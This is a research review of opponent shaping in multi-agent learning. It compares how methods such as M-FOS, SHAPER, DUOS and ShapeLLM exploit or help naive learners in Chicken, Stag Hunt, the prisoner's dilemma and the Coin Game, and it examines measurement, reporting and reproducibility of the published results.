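In the prisoner's dilemma, a shaper has to reward the learner for cooperating, at least until the learner does so reliably. In chicken, the shaper doesn't need to offer a reward, because if it always goes straight, the learner's best reply is to swerve, which gives the shaper the highest payoff in the game. In Stag Hunt, the highest payoff comes from hunting stag together, so a shaper trained only on its own return gains by helping the learner. The same methods therefore exploit naive learners in chicken and benefit them in Stag Hunt.

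### How going straight teaches the learner to swerve

Suppose the learner swerves with probability q, regardless of earlier rounds. With the payoffs of Lee and colleagues (3 each if both swerve, 4 and 1 if only one goes straight, 0 each for a crash), a shaper can proceed as follows:

1. The shaper goes straight in every round. Some rounds end in a crash, because the learner still goes straight part of the time.
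2. The learner's gradient points towards swerving, which earns 1 against this shaper, while going straight earns 0.
3. The update raises the learner's log-odds of swerving by αq(1 − q). For the fast tournament learner, α is 25 in these units, so a single match takes q from 50% to 99.8%.
4. The shaper keeps going straight and earns about 4 a round. The learner is now close to its best reply, so later updates change little.

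This is extortion by a very simple fixed policy. The shaper needs no memory, and it doesn't need a long horizon because the same policy both trains the learner and exploits it. The most a fixed policy can earn is already the highest payoff in the game, so the shaper can't do better by switching policies.

| Experiment | Shaper | Shaper earns | Learner earns | Both swerve | Highest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
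| Lu and colleagues | M-FOS | 0.97 | −1.03 | 0 | 1 |
| | LOLA | 0.94 | −0.97 | 0 | 1 |
| Lee and colleagues | SHAPER | 3.92 | 0.98 | 3 | 4 |
| | M-FOS | 3.91 | 0.98 | 3 | 4 |
| | POLA variant | 3.87 | 1.04 | 3 | 4 |
| | LOLA-OM | 3.18 | 2.34 | 3 | 4 |
| *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* | ShapeLLM | 2.98 | 1.01 | 2 | 3 |

All seven results show extraction, although LOLA-OM's is mild. The 2026 scores of M-FOS and SHAPER match what a player who always goes straight would earn if about 2% of rounds ended in a crash. Over a lifetime of 50 matches, that amounts to one match of crashes, which is a small loss compared with the gains from the rest.

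In the version by Lu and colleagues, the crash penalty of 100 points is so severe that the learner learns to swerve even against a random opponent. The shaper mainly has to avoid learning to swerve too. The scores of M-FOS and its learner sum to −0.06, which implies a crash in about 3 of every 10,000 rounds. These averages evidently leave out the opening match between two random policies, which would have lowered each score by about 0.25.

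### What happens without a shaper

In the Chicken baseline in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, two naive learners ended with unequal payoffs in all ten runs, so the shaper did not create the inequality in its score of 2.98 against 1.01. In each run, one player learned to go straight and earned 3, while the other learned to swerve and earned 1. Each player averaged 2.00 over the ten runs, which implies that each won five times. Both players would also earn 2 if both swerved, but no run ended that way.

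The shaper was almost certain to be the player who went straight and won, where its chance would otherwise have been roughly even. The learner lost about one point a round on average as a result, though a learner that would have lost the game anyway was no worse off.

*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) reports a similar baseline for players who can predict each other. One naive learner ends up always going straight and the other always swerving.

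The tournament by Lee and colleagues probably has this baseline too. Undoing the normalisation of its scores gives two naive learners about 2.5 each, the average of 4 and 1, whereas two swerving players would get 3 each.

The baseline of Lu and colleagues is harder to interpret. Their naive learners averaged 0, but the two players' payoffs sum to 0 whether both swerve or only one does. Mutual swerving is more likely here because the crash penalty is severe. In the simplified game, with a step size of 1, a single match against a random opponent raises the log-odds of swerving by about 12. Both learners then swerve almost every time, and their gradients are too weak to change that within 100 updates. If the learners in the baseline also swerved together, the shaper in this version did create the inequality.

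The starting policies can also decide the winner. In the chicken version of the ablation in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, the naive learner with the running counts won 80% of the runs, but the starting policies favoured it, with 40% of first rounds ending in its preferred outcome. When the other player's actions were labelled with different letters, 46% of first rounds favoured that player, and the learner with the running counts lost every run, earning 1.00 to its opponent's 3.00.

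A shaper facing an opponent with those same letters earned 2.99, and the opponent earned 1.01. This result is better evidence of shaping than the comparison with the 2.00 average, because the shaper beat an opponent that had always beaten a naive learner. It doesn't show which feature of the shaper mattered, because the shaper again learned more slowly than its opponent, and chicken rewards a player that is slow to give way.

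The shaper did almost as well against a learner that started out more aggressive. This learner initially swerved only 11% of the time after a crash, but still ended with a payoff of 1.05 to the shaper's 2.95. The shaper failed to gain an advantage in one run with the reversed prompt, where both models kept swerving because the shaper never tried going straight.

### When neither player swerves

In Chicken, going straight works only if the other player swerves. When Lu and colleagues paired two LOLA agents, each averaged −85.96, which implies a crash in about 86% of rounds. After one update against most random policies, a LOLA agent goes straight with high probability because it predicts that a naive opponent will respond by swerving. Two LOLA agents each wrongly predict this of the other. They make the same mistake in the Tandem game, where *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*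 (2018) describes them as trying to force compliance by "accelerating forwards".

Two shapers can avoid crashing in Chicken if one shapes more aggressively than the other. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, a LOLA agent that assumed its opponent took larger learning steps did better than one that assumed smaller steps. An agent using Stable Opponent Shaping gained the same advantage by shifting towards going straight regardless of what its opponent did.

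An early commitment can also decide who gains. When M-FOS had to start from a random policy, it scored −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87, because LOLA was already going straight after its first update. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS learn its first policy as well, it scored 0.5 to LOLA's −1.5, but crashes in about 0.5% of rounds lowered each player's average score by half a point per round.

The later tournament has a smaller penalty for crashing, but its shapers crashed much more often. When M-FOS played SHAPER, M-FOS earned 0.06 points a round and SHAPER earned 0.26. Scores this low mean that at least 93% of their rounds must have ended in a crash. Either could have secured 1 point a round by always swerving. Lee and colleagues suggest that both learned mainly to exploit because they had trained only against naive learners. A naive learner always gives way eventually, so neither shaper had needed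 to learn how to play against an opponent that doesn't.

M-FOS consequently came last of seven in the chicken tournament, with an average of 1.34, although it scored 3.91 against the naive learner. The naive learner came second with 1.53, behind only Reciprocator (1.56), which rewards an agent according to its effect on the other player's returns. The averages are close together and depend on which methods take part. Before Lee and colleagues added SHAPER, DUOS was first with 1.81 and M-FOS was also last.

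DUOS first played chicken against M-FOS using the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma. It didn't yield, and earned only 0.11 to M-FOS's 0.30. Lee and colleagues then trained a rule on chicken itself. With this rule, DUOS swerved and earned 0.98, close to the best possible payoff against a player that always goes straight.

Without SHAPER in the tournament, the new rule also raised DUOS's overall average from 1.81 to 2.11. But DUOS fell from first to third, because M-FOS's average rose from 1.60 to 2.31. Against the new rule, an opponent trained to exploit it earned 0.885 more per round than tit-for-tat did, while the same gap for the old rule was 0.020. Swerving earns more than holding out against a player that won't give way, but it also gives opponents a reason not to give way.

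### Why shaping helps the learner in Stag Hunt

In the Stag Hunt of Lee and colleagues, two stag hunters get 4 each and two hare hunters get 2 each. When a hare hunter meets a stag hunter, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets 0. No outcome pays more than 4, so a shaper cannot extract a higher average payoff than it gets when both hunt stag, however well it predicts or manipulates the learner. It can finish ahead of the learner only by hunting hare while the learner hunts stag, which leaves the shaper with 1 point less and the learner with 4 points less than if both had hunted stag.

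Shaping can still help in Stag Hunt, because naive learners often fail to coordinate. If the other player hunts stag half the time, hunting stag earns 2 on average and hunting hare earns 2.5. The gradient points towards hare, and as both players follow it, stag becomes even less attractive. A shaper can keep hunting stag despite the lower payoff, which makes stag the learner's better choice by 1 point. Once the learner switches to stag, both earn 4.

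| Experiment | Shaper | Shaper earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | M-FOS | 3.93 | 3.94 |
| | SHAPER | 3.82 | 3.85 |
| | POLA variant | 3.76 | 3.75 |
| | LOLA-OM | 3.74 | 3.73 |
| | DUOS, trained on the prisoner's dilemma | 3.36 | 2.49 |
| *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* | ShapeLLM | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The learner scores slightly higher than M-FOS and SHAPER, probably because it still sometimes hunts hare when the shaper is already hunting stag. In those rounds, the learner gets 3 and the shaper gets nothing.

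The gain over the baseline is clearest for the language models. In their version of Stag Hunt, two hare hunters get 1 each. Two naive learners averaged 1.30 each, because 90% of runs ended with both hunting hare. When a shaper replaced one of them, every run ended with both players hunting stag. In the tournament, the normalised scores suggest that two naive learners earned between 2.5 and 3 each, so M-FOS raised the learner's payoff by about a point or more.

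DUOS is the exception. Its lead of 0.87 means it hunted hare against a stag hunter in about 29 more rounds per hundred than the learner did. The learner probably did no better than it would have with another naive learner, and DUOS itself earned 0.57 less than M-FOS did against the same opponent. DUOS's rule came from the prisoner's dilemma, where exploiting a cooperator raises an agent's payoff. After Lee and colleagues trained a rule on Stag Hunt, DUOS's average in the tournament without SHAPER rose from 3.42 to 3.67.

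### Payoffs as a cause

M-FOS provides the most direct evidence that the game's payoffs determine whether the learner gains or loses. Lee and colleagues trained it to maximise its own return in both chicken and Stag Hunt, with the same settings and against the same kind of naive learner. M-FOS earned 3.91 in chicken and 3.93 in Stag Hunt, while the learner earned 0.98 in chicken and 3.94 in Stag Hunt. The difference in the learner's earnings can't come from the shaper's goal or its skill at shaping.

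The payoffs matter in two ways. They determine what the learner gets in the shaper's best outcome, and whether the learner has a reason to stay there. With the tournament payoffs, the four small games compare as follows:

| Game | Shaper's best outcome | Shaper, learner | Is the learner making its best reply? | Fixed-policy ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | defect against a cooperator | 5, 0 | no | 4.33 |
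| Matching pennies | win the round | 1, −1 | no | 0 |
| Chicken | go straight against a swerver | 4, 1 | yes | 4 |
| Stag Hunt | both hunt stag | 4, 4 | yes | 4 |

The shaper can reach and keep its best outcome with a fixed policy in Chicken and Stag Hunt, but not in the other two games, because there the learner gains by changing its play.

Payoffs also affect what happens when shapers play each other. M-FOS and SHAPER, which crashed almost constantly in chicken, each earned 3.97 against the other in Stag Hunt, where the behavior they had learned from naive learners suited both players. M-FOS came first in the Stag Hunt tournament, though it came last in the chicken tournament.

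Chicken and Stag Hunt differ in several payoffs, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of any one. A sharper test would change only one payoff in Stag Hunt, raising the reward for hunting hare against a stag hunter from 3 to 5. This would turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma and raise the fixed-policy ceiling to 4.5, above the 4 points from mutual cooperation. If payoffs work as the table suggests, a shaper retrained on the new game should start to exploit the learner. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* did the opposite, raising only the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and the two models learned to cooperate.

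## Lopsided outcomes in the Coin Game

In the Coin Game, extraction would mean that the learner learns to leave the shaper's coins alone while the shaper keeps taking the learner's. The learner becomes more cooperative, but its return falls. A shaper can also build a large lead just by reaching coins first, and the scores alone aren't always enough to tell which happened.

### The payoffs of one exchange

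Suppose the grid holds one coin of each colour. Whoever takes a coin gains 1 point, and the coin's owner loses 2 points if the other player takes it. If both players go for the same coin, assume each gets it half the time.

| What the players do | Shaper earns | Learner earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each takes only its own coin | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both go for both coins | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaper goes for both, learner only for its own | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
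| Shaper takes both coins | 2 | −2 | 0 |

If both players start by taking every coin and the learner then stops taking the shaper's coins, their total rises from 0 to 1. The shaper gets all of the gain. The learner loses the half point it used to get from the shaper's coin and gets nothing in return, because the shaper still competes for the learner's coin.

The two players' total return is the number of own-colour pickups minus the number of other-colour pickups. A player who takes its own coin adds 1 to the total, and a player who takes the other's coin subtracts 1, because the taker gains one point and the other player loses two. If the shaper takes both colours equally often, the total is positive only if the learner takes more of its own coins than of the shaper's.

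A difference in speed also produces a very lopsided outcome when neither player has learned to cooperate. Suppose both players take coins regardless of colour, and the faster one takes two of the three red coins and two of the three blue ones. The faster player earns 4 − 2 = 2 points and the slower player earns 2 − 4 = −2, for a total of zero.

### M-FOS against a PPO learner

Lu and colleagues gave the PPO learner a small convolutional network, which suits grid inputs. The network has no memory, so the learner can react to where the players and coins are now but not to which coins each player took earlier.

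M-FOS uses one network to choose moves and another, the meta-policy, to summarize each match. The first network clears its memory after every match, while the meta-policy's summary stays fixed throughout the next one. PPO trains both networks together over lifetimes of 16 matches, each 16 steps long.

| Pair | First player | Second player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS and PPO learner | 44.26 | −24.62 | 19.64 |
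| Two PPO learners | 4.25 | 4.25 | 8.50 |
| Two M-FOS agents | 20.56 | 20.56 | 41.12 |

These scores are totals over a lifetime, which has 240 steps that give rewards, so the PPO learners' score of 4.25 is only about 0.02 per step. That is close to the 0 that Lu and colleagues expect from players who ignore colour.

M-FOS harmed the learner, which earned 28.87 points less than it would have with another PPO learner. The outcome was also extraction if we take the 20.56 of two M-FOS agents as the value of mutual cooperation, but that benchmark is low. On a 3×3 grid with wrap-around edges, a player needs about one and a half steps on average to reach a randomly placed coin. Two skilled players who collected only their own coins could therefore each earn about two thirds of a point per step, or half that if the grid held one coin at a time. Two M-FOS agents earned 0.09 per step, and M-FOS earned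 0.18 from the learner. Compared with skilled cooperation, M-FOS harmed the learner and still earned less than it could have by cooperating.

### More cooperative behaviour, lower return

Lu and colleagues also plotted the learner's probability of picking up its own coin over the lifetime and found that it picked up more of its own coins against M-FOS. This fits the total return, which implies that the learner took about 20 more of its own coins than of M-FOS's if M-FOS took both colours equally often.

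Lu and colleagues' conference slides summarise the result as "MFOS positively influences PPO", which fairly describes the learner's choice of coins but not its return. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a survey of threats in systems of interacting AI agents, goes further and describes M-FOS as guiding a naive PPO partner towards socially optimal cooperation. The combined return more than doubled, from 8.50 to 19.64, but it stayed below half of what two M-FOS agents earned together, and the learner ended up with a loss. The M-FOS paper uses "socially optimal" for M-FOS agents that play each other.

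Even the learner's change in behaviour may be less cooperative than it looks. A higher probability of picking up its own colour doesn't measure how many coins it collected. The scores would also fit a learner that collected no coins while M-FOS took 32 of its own and 12 of the learner's.

In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024), Zhou, Hong and Kao found in their own experiments that a naive learner collected far fewer coins when it played M-FOS. They take this as support for the view that M-FOS suppresses the learner's learning instead of shaping it.

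### SHAPER and the problem of skill

That view comes from Khan and colleagues, who noticed the problem while training their own shapers. By the end of training, a shaper has seen the game many times, while each new learner starts from scratch. By picking up every coin first, the shaper could leave the learner with too little reward to learn from.

They responded by changing the players' view of the grid, so that each player always sees itself at the centre. They then checked that a new learner could collect roughly as many coins as a competent opponent. With this version of the game, they got the following average scores per match:

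| Agent paired with a naive learner | Agent earns | Learner earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 4.63 | −3.35 | 1.28 |
| Good Shepherd | 5.44 | −4.17 | 1.27 |
| M-FOS, trained with evolution strategies | 3.13 | 2.27 | 5.40 |
| M-FOS, trained with PPO | 0.94 | −0.23 | 0.71 |
| Pre-trained naive learner, now frozen | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.40 |
| Another naive learner | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

The frozen agent controls for skill. Its experience gave it a lead of 1 point a match over a newcomer. SHAPER's lead was about 8 points, so familiarity with the game explains little of it. The control is imperfect, because the frozen agent never practised against a series of newcomers as SHAPER did.

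The naive learner did much better with M-FOS here than in the original experiment, at least when Khan and colleagues trained M-FOS with evolution strategies, which try many random variations of a network and move towards the better ones. The learner earned 2 points a match more than it did with another naive learner. This result comes closest to the survey's description, but the survey's claim is about M-FOS in general, and the learner got no such benefit from the same design trained with PPO.

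To see how SHAPER got its lead, Khan and colleagues tracked the colour of each player's latest pickup. SHAPER's next pickup was its own colour only 15% of the time when neither player had taken a coin yet, and 25% of the time when the learner had already taken a coin of its own colour. In early matches, SHAPER opened with its own colour slightly more often than with the learner's, which Khan and colleagues think encouraged the learner to prefer its own coins. Later in the lifetime, it became more common for the learner to have last taken its own coin and SHAPER to have last taken one of the learner's. SHAPER then took its own colour about a quarter of the time, which they interpret as an occasional reward that keeps the learner from turning to pure defection.

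The naive learner did worse against SHAPER with more time to learn. When Khan and colleagues extended lifetimes to 5,000 matches, its loss rose from 3.35 to 4.84 a match. SHAPER earned 5.21, so their combined score fell to 0.37, below the 0.75 that two naive learners earned together over the same period.

The Good Shepherd extracted as much as SHAPER with a single fixed policy and no memory, which suggests that shaping in this game doesn't require careful tracking of the learner. Khan and colleagues explain that an agent can often infer what just happened from the current position. If both players and a coin are on the same square, for example, the players have almost certainly gone for the same coin, so one of them was after the other's colour. An agent can punish this without memory. They warn that because the game permits such simple shaping strategies, it is a poor test of shaping over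 long sequences of actions.

### The 2026 reruns

Lee and colleagues reran M-FOS with its authors' code, then entered M-FOS and SHAPER in a Coin Game tournament with the kind of PPO learner used in the original experiment. The rerun's results are sums over a lifetime, as in the original experiment, while the tournament's are averages per step.

| Experiment | Shaper earns | Learner earns | Total |
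|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS, original | 44.26 | −24.62 | 19.64 |
| M-FOS, rerun with the authors' code | 70.89 | −75.00 | −4.11 |
| M-FOS, tournament (per step) | 0.411 | −0.447 | −0.036 |
| SHAPER, tournament (per step) | 0.534 | −0.754 | −0.220 |

M-FOS earned 60% more in the rerun than in the original, and the learner lost three times as much. More importantly, their combined total, which had risen well above the baseline in 2022, was slightly negative in the rerun. The players took at least as many of each other's coins as of their own, so there is no sign that the learner had become more cooperative overall. It may have grabbed both colours or collected very little. Either way, M-FOS seems to have led in 2026 because it was faster, not because a cooperative learner gave way to a greedy shaper.

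The reruns don't show why the total changed. Results varied between training seeds, and only two of the three met the target that Lee and colleagues had set. The tournament game also has a fifth action, staying put, which the original version lacks. M-FOS may have learned different strategies in different training runs.

The combined score of SHAPER and the learner is too low for a difference in speed to explain. Together they took 0.22 more of each other's coins per step than of their own, probably because of SHAPER. SHAPER and its opponent together lost between 0.22 and 0.27 per step with each of its four opponents, while the total for every pairing without SHAPER was within 0.06 of zero. Once we undo their normalisation, the self-play scores suggest that two copies of SHAPER together lost about twice as much. SHAPER therefore seems to favour any opponent's coins over its own. These coins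 earn it no more than its own, but taking them may prevent a new learner from discovering that its own coins are worth collecting.

None of the tournament's ten pairings had a clearly positive total. Cooperation was possible, however. When Lee and colleagues trained M-FOS and a variant of DUOS for self-play outside the tournament, each agent earned about 0.07 per step over a lifetime, though this is only around a tenth of what skilled cooperators could earn.

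### A lead without shaping

DUOS shows how large a lead ordinary learning can produce. A grid has too many situations for DUOS to adjust its policy in each one separately, so Lee and colleagues gave it a simpler rule for the Coin Game. It divides play into nine scenarios according to what each player last picked up in the match: nothing, a coin of its own colour or a coin of the other's. After each match, the rule assigns a multiplier α between −1 and 1 to each scenario c, and the policy takes a step along

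Σₜ α(cₜ) Âₜ ∇θ log π(aₜ),

where π(aₜ) is the probability the policy gave to the action at step t, and Âₜ estimates how much better the return was than expected. With every multiplier at 1, this is REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely if they led to better returns than expected.

After training, all the multipliers were between 0.99 and 1.00, so DUOS had learned to be an ordinary learner. Lee and colleagues think this is probably because the rule can only shrink or reverse the ordinary step in each scenario. The limit of 15 updates per lifetime may also have contributed, because any multiplier below 1 slows DUOS's own progress.

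DUOS still earned 0.230 per step against the PPO learner's −0.216, and finished ahead with all three training seeds. Since its rule did no shaping, the lead must come from other differences between the two learners. DUOS uses a different network and optimiser, and its policy receives the current scenario, which gives it a little memory of past pickups. The two players' rewards summed to 0.014 per step, almost exactly what we would expect if one player were simply better at collecting coins.

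Reciprocator, which is meant to shape its opponents, lost heavily to the PPO agent, a naive learner, by −0.272 to 0.259. Lee and colleagues note that Reciprocator's shaping needs more matches to work than a tournament lifetime allows.

M-FOS led the PPO learner by 0.86 per step. DUOS achieved just over half that lead without shaping, even though it had to learn the game during the lifetime. M-FOS begins each lifetime with a trained network, so its lead is weak evidence of shaping unless the learner's coin counts or the total return also change in the expected way.

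*Best Response Shaping* (2024), by Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, tests agents against opponents that already know how to play. One scripted opponent takes the shortest path to every coin, and another does the same but never picks up the agent's coins. A third uses tree search, playing out many possible continuations to approximate the best reply. These tests show whether the agent retaliates when another player takes its coins, and whether the other player benefits from cooperating with it. They also largely remove the advantage an agent gets from knowing the game better than its opponent. They can't show how an agent influences a naive learner, because these opponents don't learn.

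## How lopsided outcomes are measured and how far the numbers agree

The small matrix games largely avoid the Coin Game's problem of telling shaping from skill, because choosing between two actions takes no practice. But scores in these games depend on when researchers measure them, what the players can see, and which payoffs the game uses. In the prisoner's dilemma, three teams measured M-FOS against naive learners and got similar results, while the two teams that measured SHAPER got very different ones.

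### Whole lifetimes and final matches

A lifetime average includes the early matches, in which a shaper may give up points to make the learner cooperate, while a score from the end of the lifetime excludes them. The choice also affects how badly the opponent appears to do. DUOS's opponent earned only slightly less than the mutual-defection payoff over the whole lifetime, but little more than half of it in the last match.

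Lu and colleagues report lifetime averages, as do Lee and colleagues, but Khan and colleagues report "converged reward". In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, they give scores of −0.1 for SHAPER and −2.8 for the learner, which implies that the learner cooperated in nearly every round and SHAPER in about one in ten. A new learner would have to start cooperating almost immediately for these to be lifetime averages, so the scores more likely describe play late in the lifetime.

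Scores and rankings also depend on the length of the lifetime. Lee and colleagues scored their prisoner's dilemma tournament after 10 and 50 matches. DUOS averaged 1.95 against all opponents after 10 matches and 2.18 after 50. An earlier version of DUOS, which had not trained against exploiters, came third after 10 matches and first after 50.

Discounting within a match makes less difference. With a discount factor of 0.96, the first round carries 4% of the weight, compared with 5% in an undiscounted match of 20 rounds.

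### Testing a learner that has stopped learning

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* describes no updates during its 100 test games, so the learner had probably stopped learning, although the paper does not state this outright. The scores barely changed when the games grew from 20 rounds to 100, as we would expect from fixed policies.

The test is harder for M-FOS, SHAPER and DUOS, because each must shape new learners that keep updating. When Khan and colleagues stopped the learner's updates after two matches, SHAPER earned −0.8 and the learner −2.0. SHAPER gained much less than it did from learners that kept updating, though the comparison is rough because SHAPER also scored lower in another of their memory tests than in their main results. Stopping the updates before the learner cooperates limits what a shaper can gain, but the shaper keeps its advantage if the learner has already learned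 to accept exploitation.

The scores from this test don't fit the description of SHAPER's behaviour. Khan and colleagues found that SHAPER switched to defection once the learner stopped updating, but the two averages imply that it cooperated in about 40% of rounds. The averages and the description probably cover different stretches of play.

### What the players can see

The clearest test of how much information matters compares the two versions of M-FOS in Lee and colleagues' tournament. Against the naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the history-based version earned 0.75 points per round less than the version that has access to the learner's policy, and the learner earned 0.75 more against it. However, the two versions also use different networks.

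Having more information does not guarantee that an agent will earn more than its opponent. Reciprocator receives the opponent's policy and payoffs and plays 2,048 unscored practice matches against that policy before each update, or about 100,000 over a lifetime of 50 scored matches. It earned 1.08 against the naive learner, which earned 1.93.

The learner's information also matters. The PPO learners in Khan and colleagues' study and in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* estimate their gradients from play, so their updates are noisier than the exact gradient steps of the naive learners in the other two studies.

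The shapers also differ widely in how much they train before the tournament. From Lee and colleagues' training settings, we estimate that SHAPER plays about 10 million lifetimes in the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS about 4 million and DUOS about 1 million. LOLA-OM does not train before the tournament.

### Putting the payoffs on one scale

To compare prisoner's dilemma scores from different studies, we can set mutual defection to 0 and mutual cooperation to 1. A score x then becomes

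(x − P)/(R − P).

In the 2022 experiment, P is −2 and R is −1, so M-FOS's −0.51 becomes 1.49 and the learner's −2.14 becomes −0.14. In the 2026 tournament, P is 1 and R is 3, so M-FOS's 3.88 becomes 1.44 and the learner's 1.08 becomes 0.04. The language models' game also has P = 1 and R = 3, so ShapeLLM's 3.96 becomes 1.48 and its learner's 0.10 becomes −0.45.

After the conversion, the three shapers seem almost equally successful, but only two of the four payoffs are the same across the games. The reward for defecting on a cooperator, T, becomes 2 in the first two games but only 1.5 in ShapeLLM's, where the original payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0. ShapeLLM therefore came within 0.02 of the highest possible score, while M-FOS was about half a point short.

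To correct for this difference, the last column of the table gives the shaper's gain over mutual cooperation as a share of the largest possible gain, (x − R)/(T − R).

| Experiment | Shaper | Learner | Possible scores | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS, Lu and colleagues | 1.49 | −0.14 | −1 to 2 | 49% |
| M-FOS, Khan and colleagues | 1.4 | −0.3 | −1 to 2 | 40% |
| M-FOS, rerun by Lee and colleagues | 1.52, 1.53 | −0.17, −0.18 | −1 to 2 | 52%, 53% |
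| M-FOS, tournament | 1.44 | 0.04 | −0.5 to 2 | 44% |
| DUOS, tournament | 1.48 | −0.05 | −0.5 to 2 | 48% |
| SHAPER, Khan and colleagues | 1.9 | −0.8 | −1 to 2 | 90% |
| SHAPER, tournament | 1.27 | 0.29 | −0.5 to 2 | 27% |
| ShapeLLM | 1.48 | −0.45 | −0.5 to 1.5 | 96% |

The lowest possible score also differs. The learner in ShapeLLM scored close to the minimum of −0.5, while the learner in M-FOS (2022) scored far above its minimum of −1.

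Converting the scores afterwards can't undo the effect of payoffs on learning. Doubling every payoff doubles the steps of a learner that follows the exact gradient. The naive learners of 2022 and 2026 both have a nominal step size of 1 in this game, but the gap between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection is twice as large in the 2026 version, so the later learner's step size is twice as large on the common scale.

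M-FOS's share stays between 40% and 53% despite these differences. SHAPER's falls from 90% to 27%, and several changes could have contributed. The tournament uses a different learner and averages over the whole lifetime. It also trained SHAPER for 1,000 generations, following SHAPER's own configuration files, although the SHAPER paper lists 5,000.

Lee and colleagues checked the effect of the match format by training a version of SHAPER on lifetimes of 100 matches with 100 rounds each. It earned 3.63 points in that format but only 2.67 in the tournament's format of 50 matches with 20 rounds each, less than the 3 points from mutual cooperation. The format can't account for the whole gap between the two studies, because even a score of 3.63 represents only 32% of the possible gain.

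### Reporting the better of two optimisers

Lu and colleagues' main table gives only the result from the better of M-FOS's two optimisers against each opponent, but their appendix gives both.

| Opponent | M-FOS with PPO | M-FOS with genetic algorithm | Main table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −0.745 | −0.51 |
| LOLA | −1.03 | −0.73 | −0.73 |
| M-MAML | −0.84 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Average | −0.79 | −0.72 | −0.64 |

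The averages are our own calculation. Selecting the best result for each opponent makes M-FOS look stronger than it was with either optimiser alone. It also affects Lu and colleagues' point that both the naive learner and LOLA earned less against M-FOS than they would have from mutual defection, because the naive learner fell below that level only against the PPO version, and LOLA only against the genetic-algorithm version.

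Choosing the result with the highest shaper score also selected the worse outcome for all three opponents. A table of best results can therefore overstate how often a method exploits others.

The optimiser made an even larger difference in Khan and colleagues' grid-world prisoner's dilemma, where M-FOS earned 15.49 per episode with evolution strategies and 7.42 with PPO.

Tuning can have a similar effect. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* tuned the shaper for different games and opponents, partly because the default settings gave very different outcomes across random seeds.

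In matching pennies, the researchers also cut the naive learners' learning rate to a tenth of its usual value, because pairs of naive learners had otherwise settled into deterministic play. The near-zero baseline scores partly reflect this adjustment.

### Which results other researchers could reproduce

Lee and colleagues provide the most extensive reproduction record, from checks they ran before their tournament. They wrote down almost every check and its pass rule in advance. The table lists the main checks in the small games.

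| Method and game | Target | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS, prisoner's dilemma | −0.51 ± 0.1; learner −2.14 ± 0.2 | −0.476, −0.474; learner −2.174, −2.176 | passed |
| M-FOS, matching pennies | at least 0.18 | 0.194 | passed |
| M-FOS, chicken | more than the learner | 3.94; learner 0.99 | passed |
| SHAPER, prisoner's dilemma | 3.15 | 2.97 | fell short |
| SHAPER, matching pennies | 0.34 and 0.52 in the two seats | 0.72 and 0.76 | passed |
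| Reciprocator, prisoner's dilemma | 5 of 8 seeds | 0 of 8 with the paper's formula, 8 of 8 with the released code | passed with the code |
| LOQA, prisoner's dilemma | 2 of 3 seeds | 1 of 3 with the paper's settings, 0 of 3 with the code's | failed |
| Advantage Alignment, prisoner's dilemma | the published policy | 0 of 3 with each of two payoff tables | failed |

The M-FOS result is the strongest of these replications, because both players' scores are close to the originals and none of the researchers who repeated the experiment worked on the original paper. The M-FOS experiments by Khan and colleagues are less independent, because Lu, Willi and Foerster worked on both papers. But in the Coin Game, the rerun of M-FOS gave a much more lopsided result than the original.

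SHAPER's shortfall in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't show that the published score was wrong. After training in the longer match format, SHAPER earned 2.67 and 3.63 in the two formats. The target was the midpoint of those scores, so training in the shorter format had to recover at least half of the loss. One of three seeds reached the target, and Lee and colleagues entered SHAPER in the tournament with a warning about this result.

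LOQA and Advantage Alignment, which shape opponents through estimates of the opponents' values, did not enter the tournament because they failed their checks. The small number of seeds limits the evidence against LOQA's published result. A method that works on 70% of seeds would still fail about one time in five if it had to succeed on at least two of three seeds.

The failure of Advantage Alignment is harder to interpret. The released code covers other environments but not the prisoner's dilemma experiment, and the paper does not give the payoffs. Lee and colleagues rebuilt the method on LOQA's code and tried two payoff tables. The failure could come from the method, the missing details or the LOQA code, which had not reproduced LOQA's own result.

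Lee and colleagues also rebuilt COALA-PG, a shaping method by Meulemans and colleagues. Their version passed a check against naive learners but did not reproduce a published result from training with a mixture of opponents.

### A tournament run by one method's developers

The tournament comes from a preprint that introduces DUOS and also sets the opponents, match format and scoring, all of which affect the ranking. The preprint rescales each game's scores so that the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then averages them across games. DUOS has the highest average over the five games, 0.815, followed by SHAPER with 0.713, although DUOS comes first only in the prisoner's dilemma.

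DUOS is ahead of SHAPER only because of chicken. Average scores in that game range only from 1.34 to 1.56, so rescaling turns a small difference into a large one. DUOS's 1.52 becomes 0.829, while SHAPER's 1.35 becomes 0.032. On average across the other four games, SHAPER leads by 0.88 to 0.81.

The raw scores for each pairing don't depend on this rescaling, and they are better evidence of who exploits whom. Some of the published results are also unfavorable to DUOS, the authors' own method. M-FOS does better in the Coin Game than its paper reported, while DUOS loses most of its prisoner's dilemma pairings and its Coin Game rule turns out to be ordinary learning. These results make selective reporting less of a concern, but independent runs of DUOS would still be valuable.

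### The figures needed to check a claim

For a two-action game, a claim of extraction or harm would be checkable with a short set of figures:

- **The four payoffs** that the players used in training and testing.
- **The share of rounds that ended in each of the four joint outcomes**, for each trained shaper, over the whole lifetime and in the last match.
- **The same shares for two naive learners** under the same conditions.
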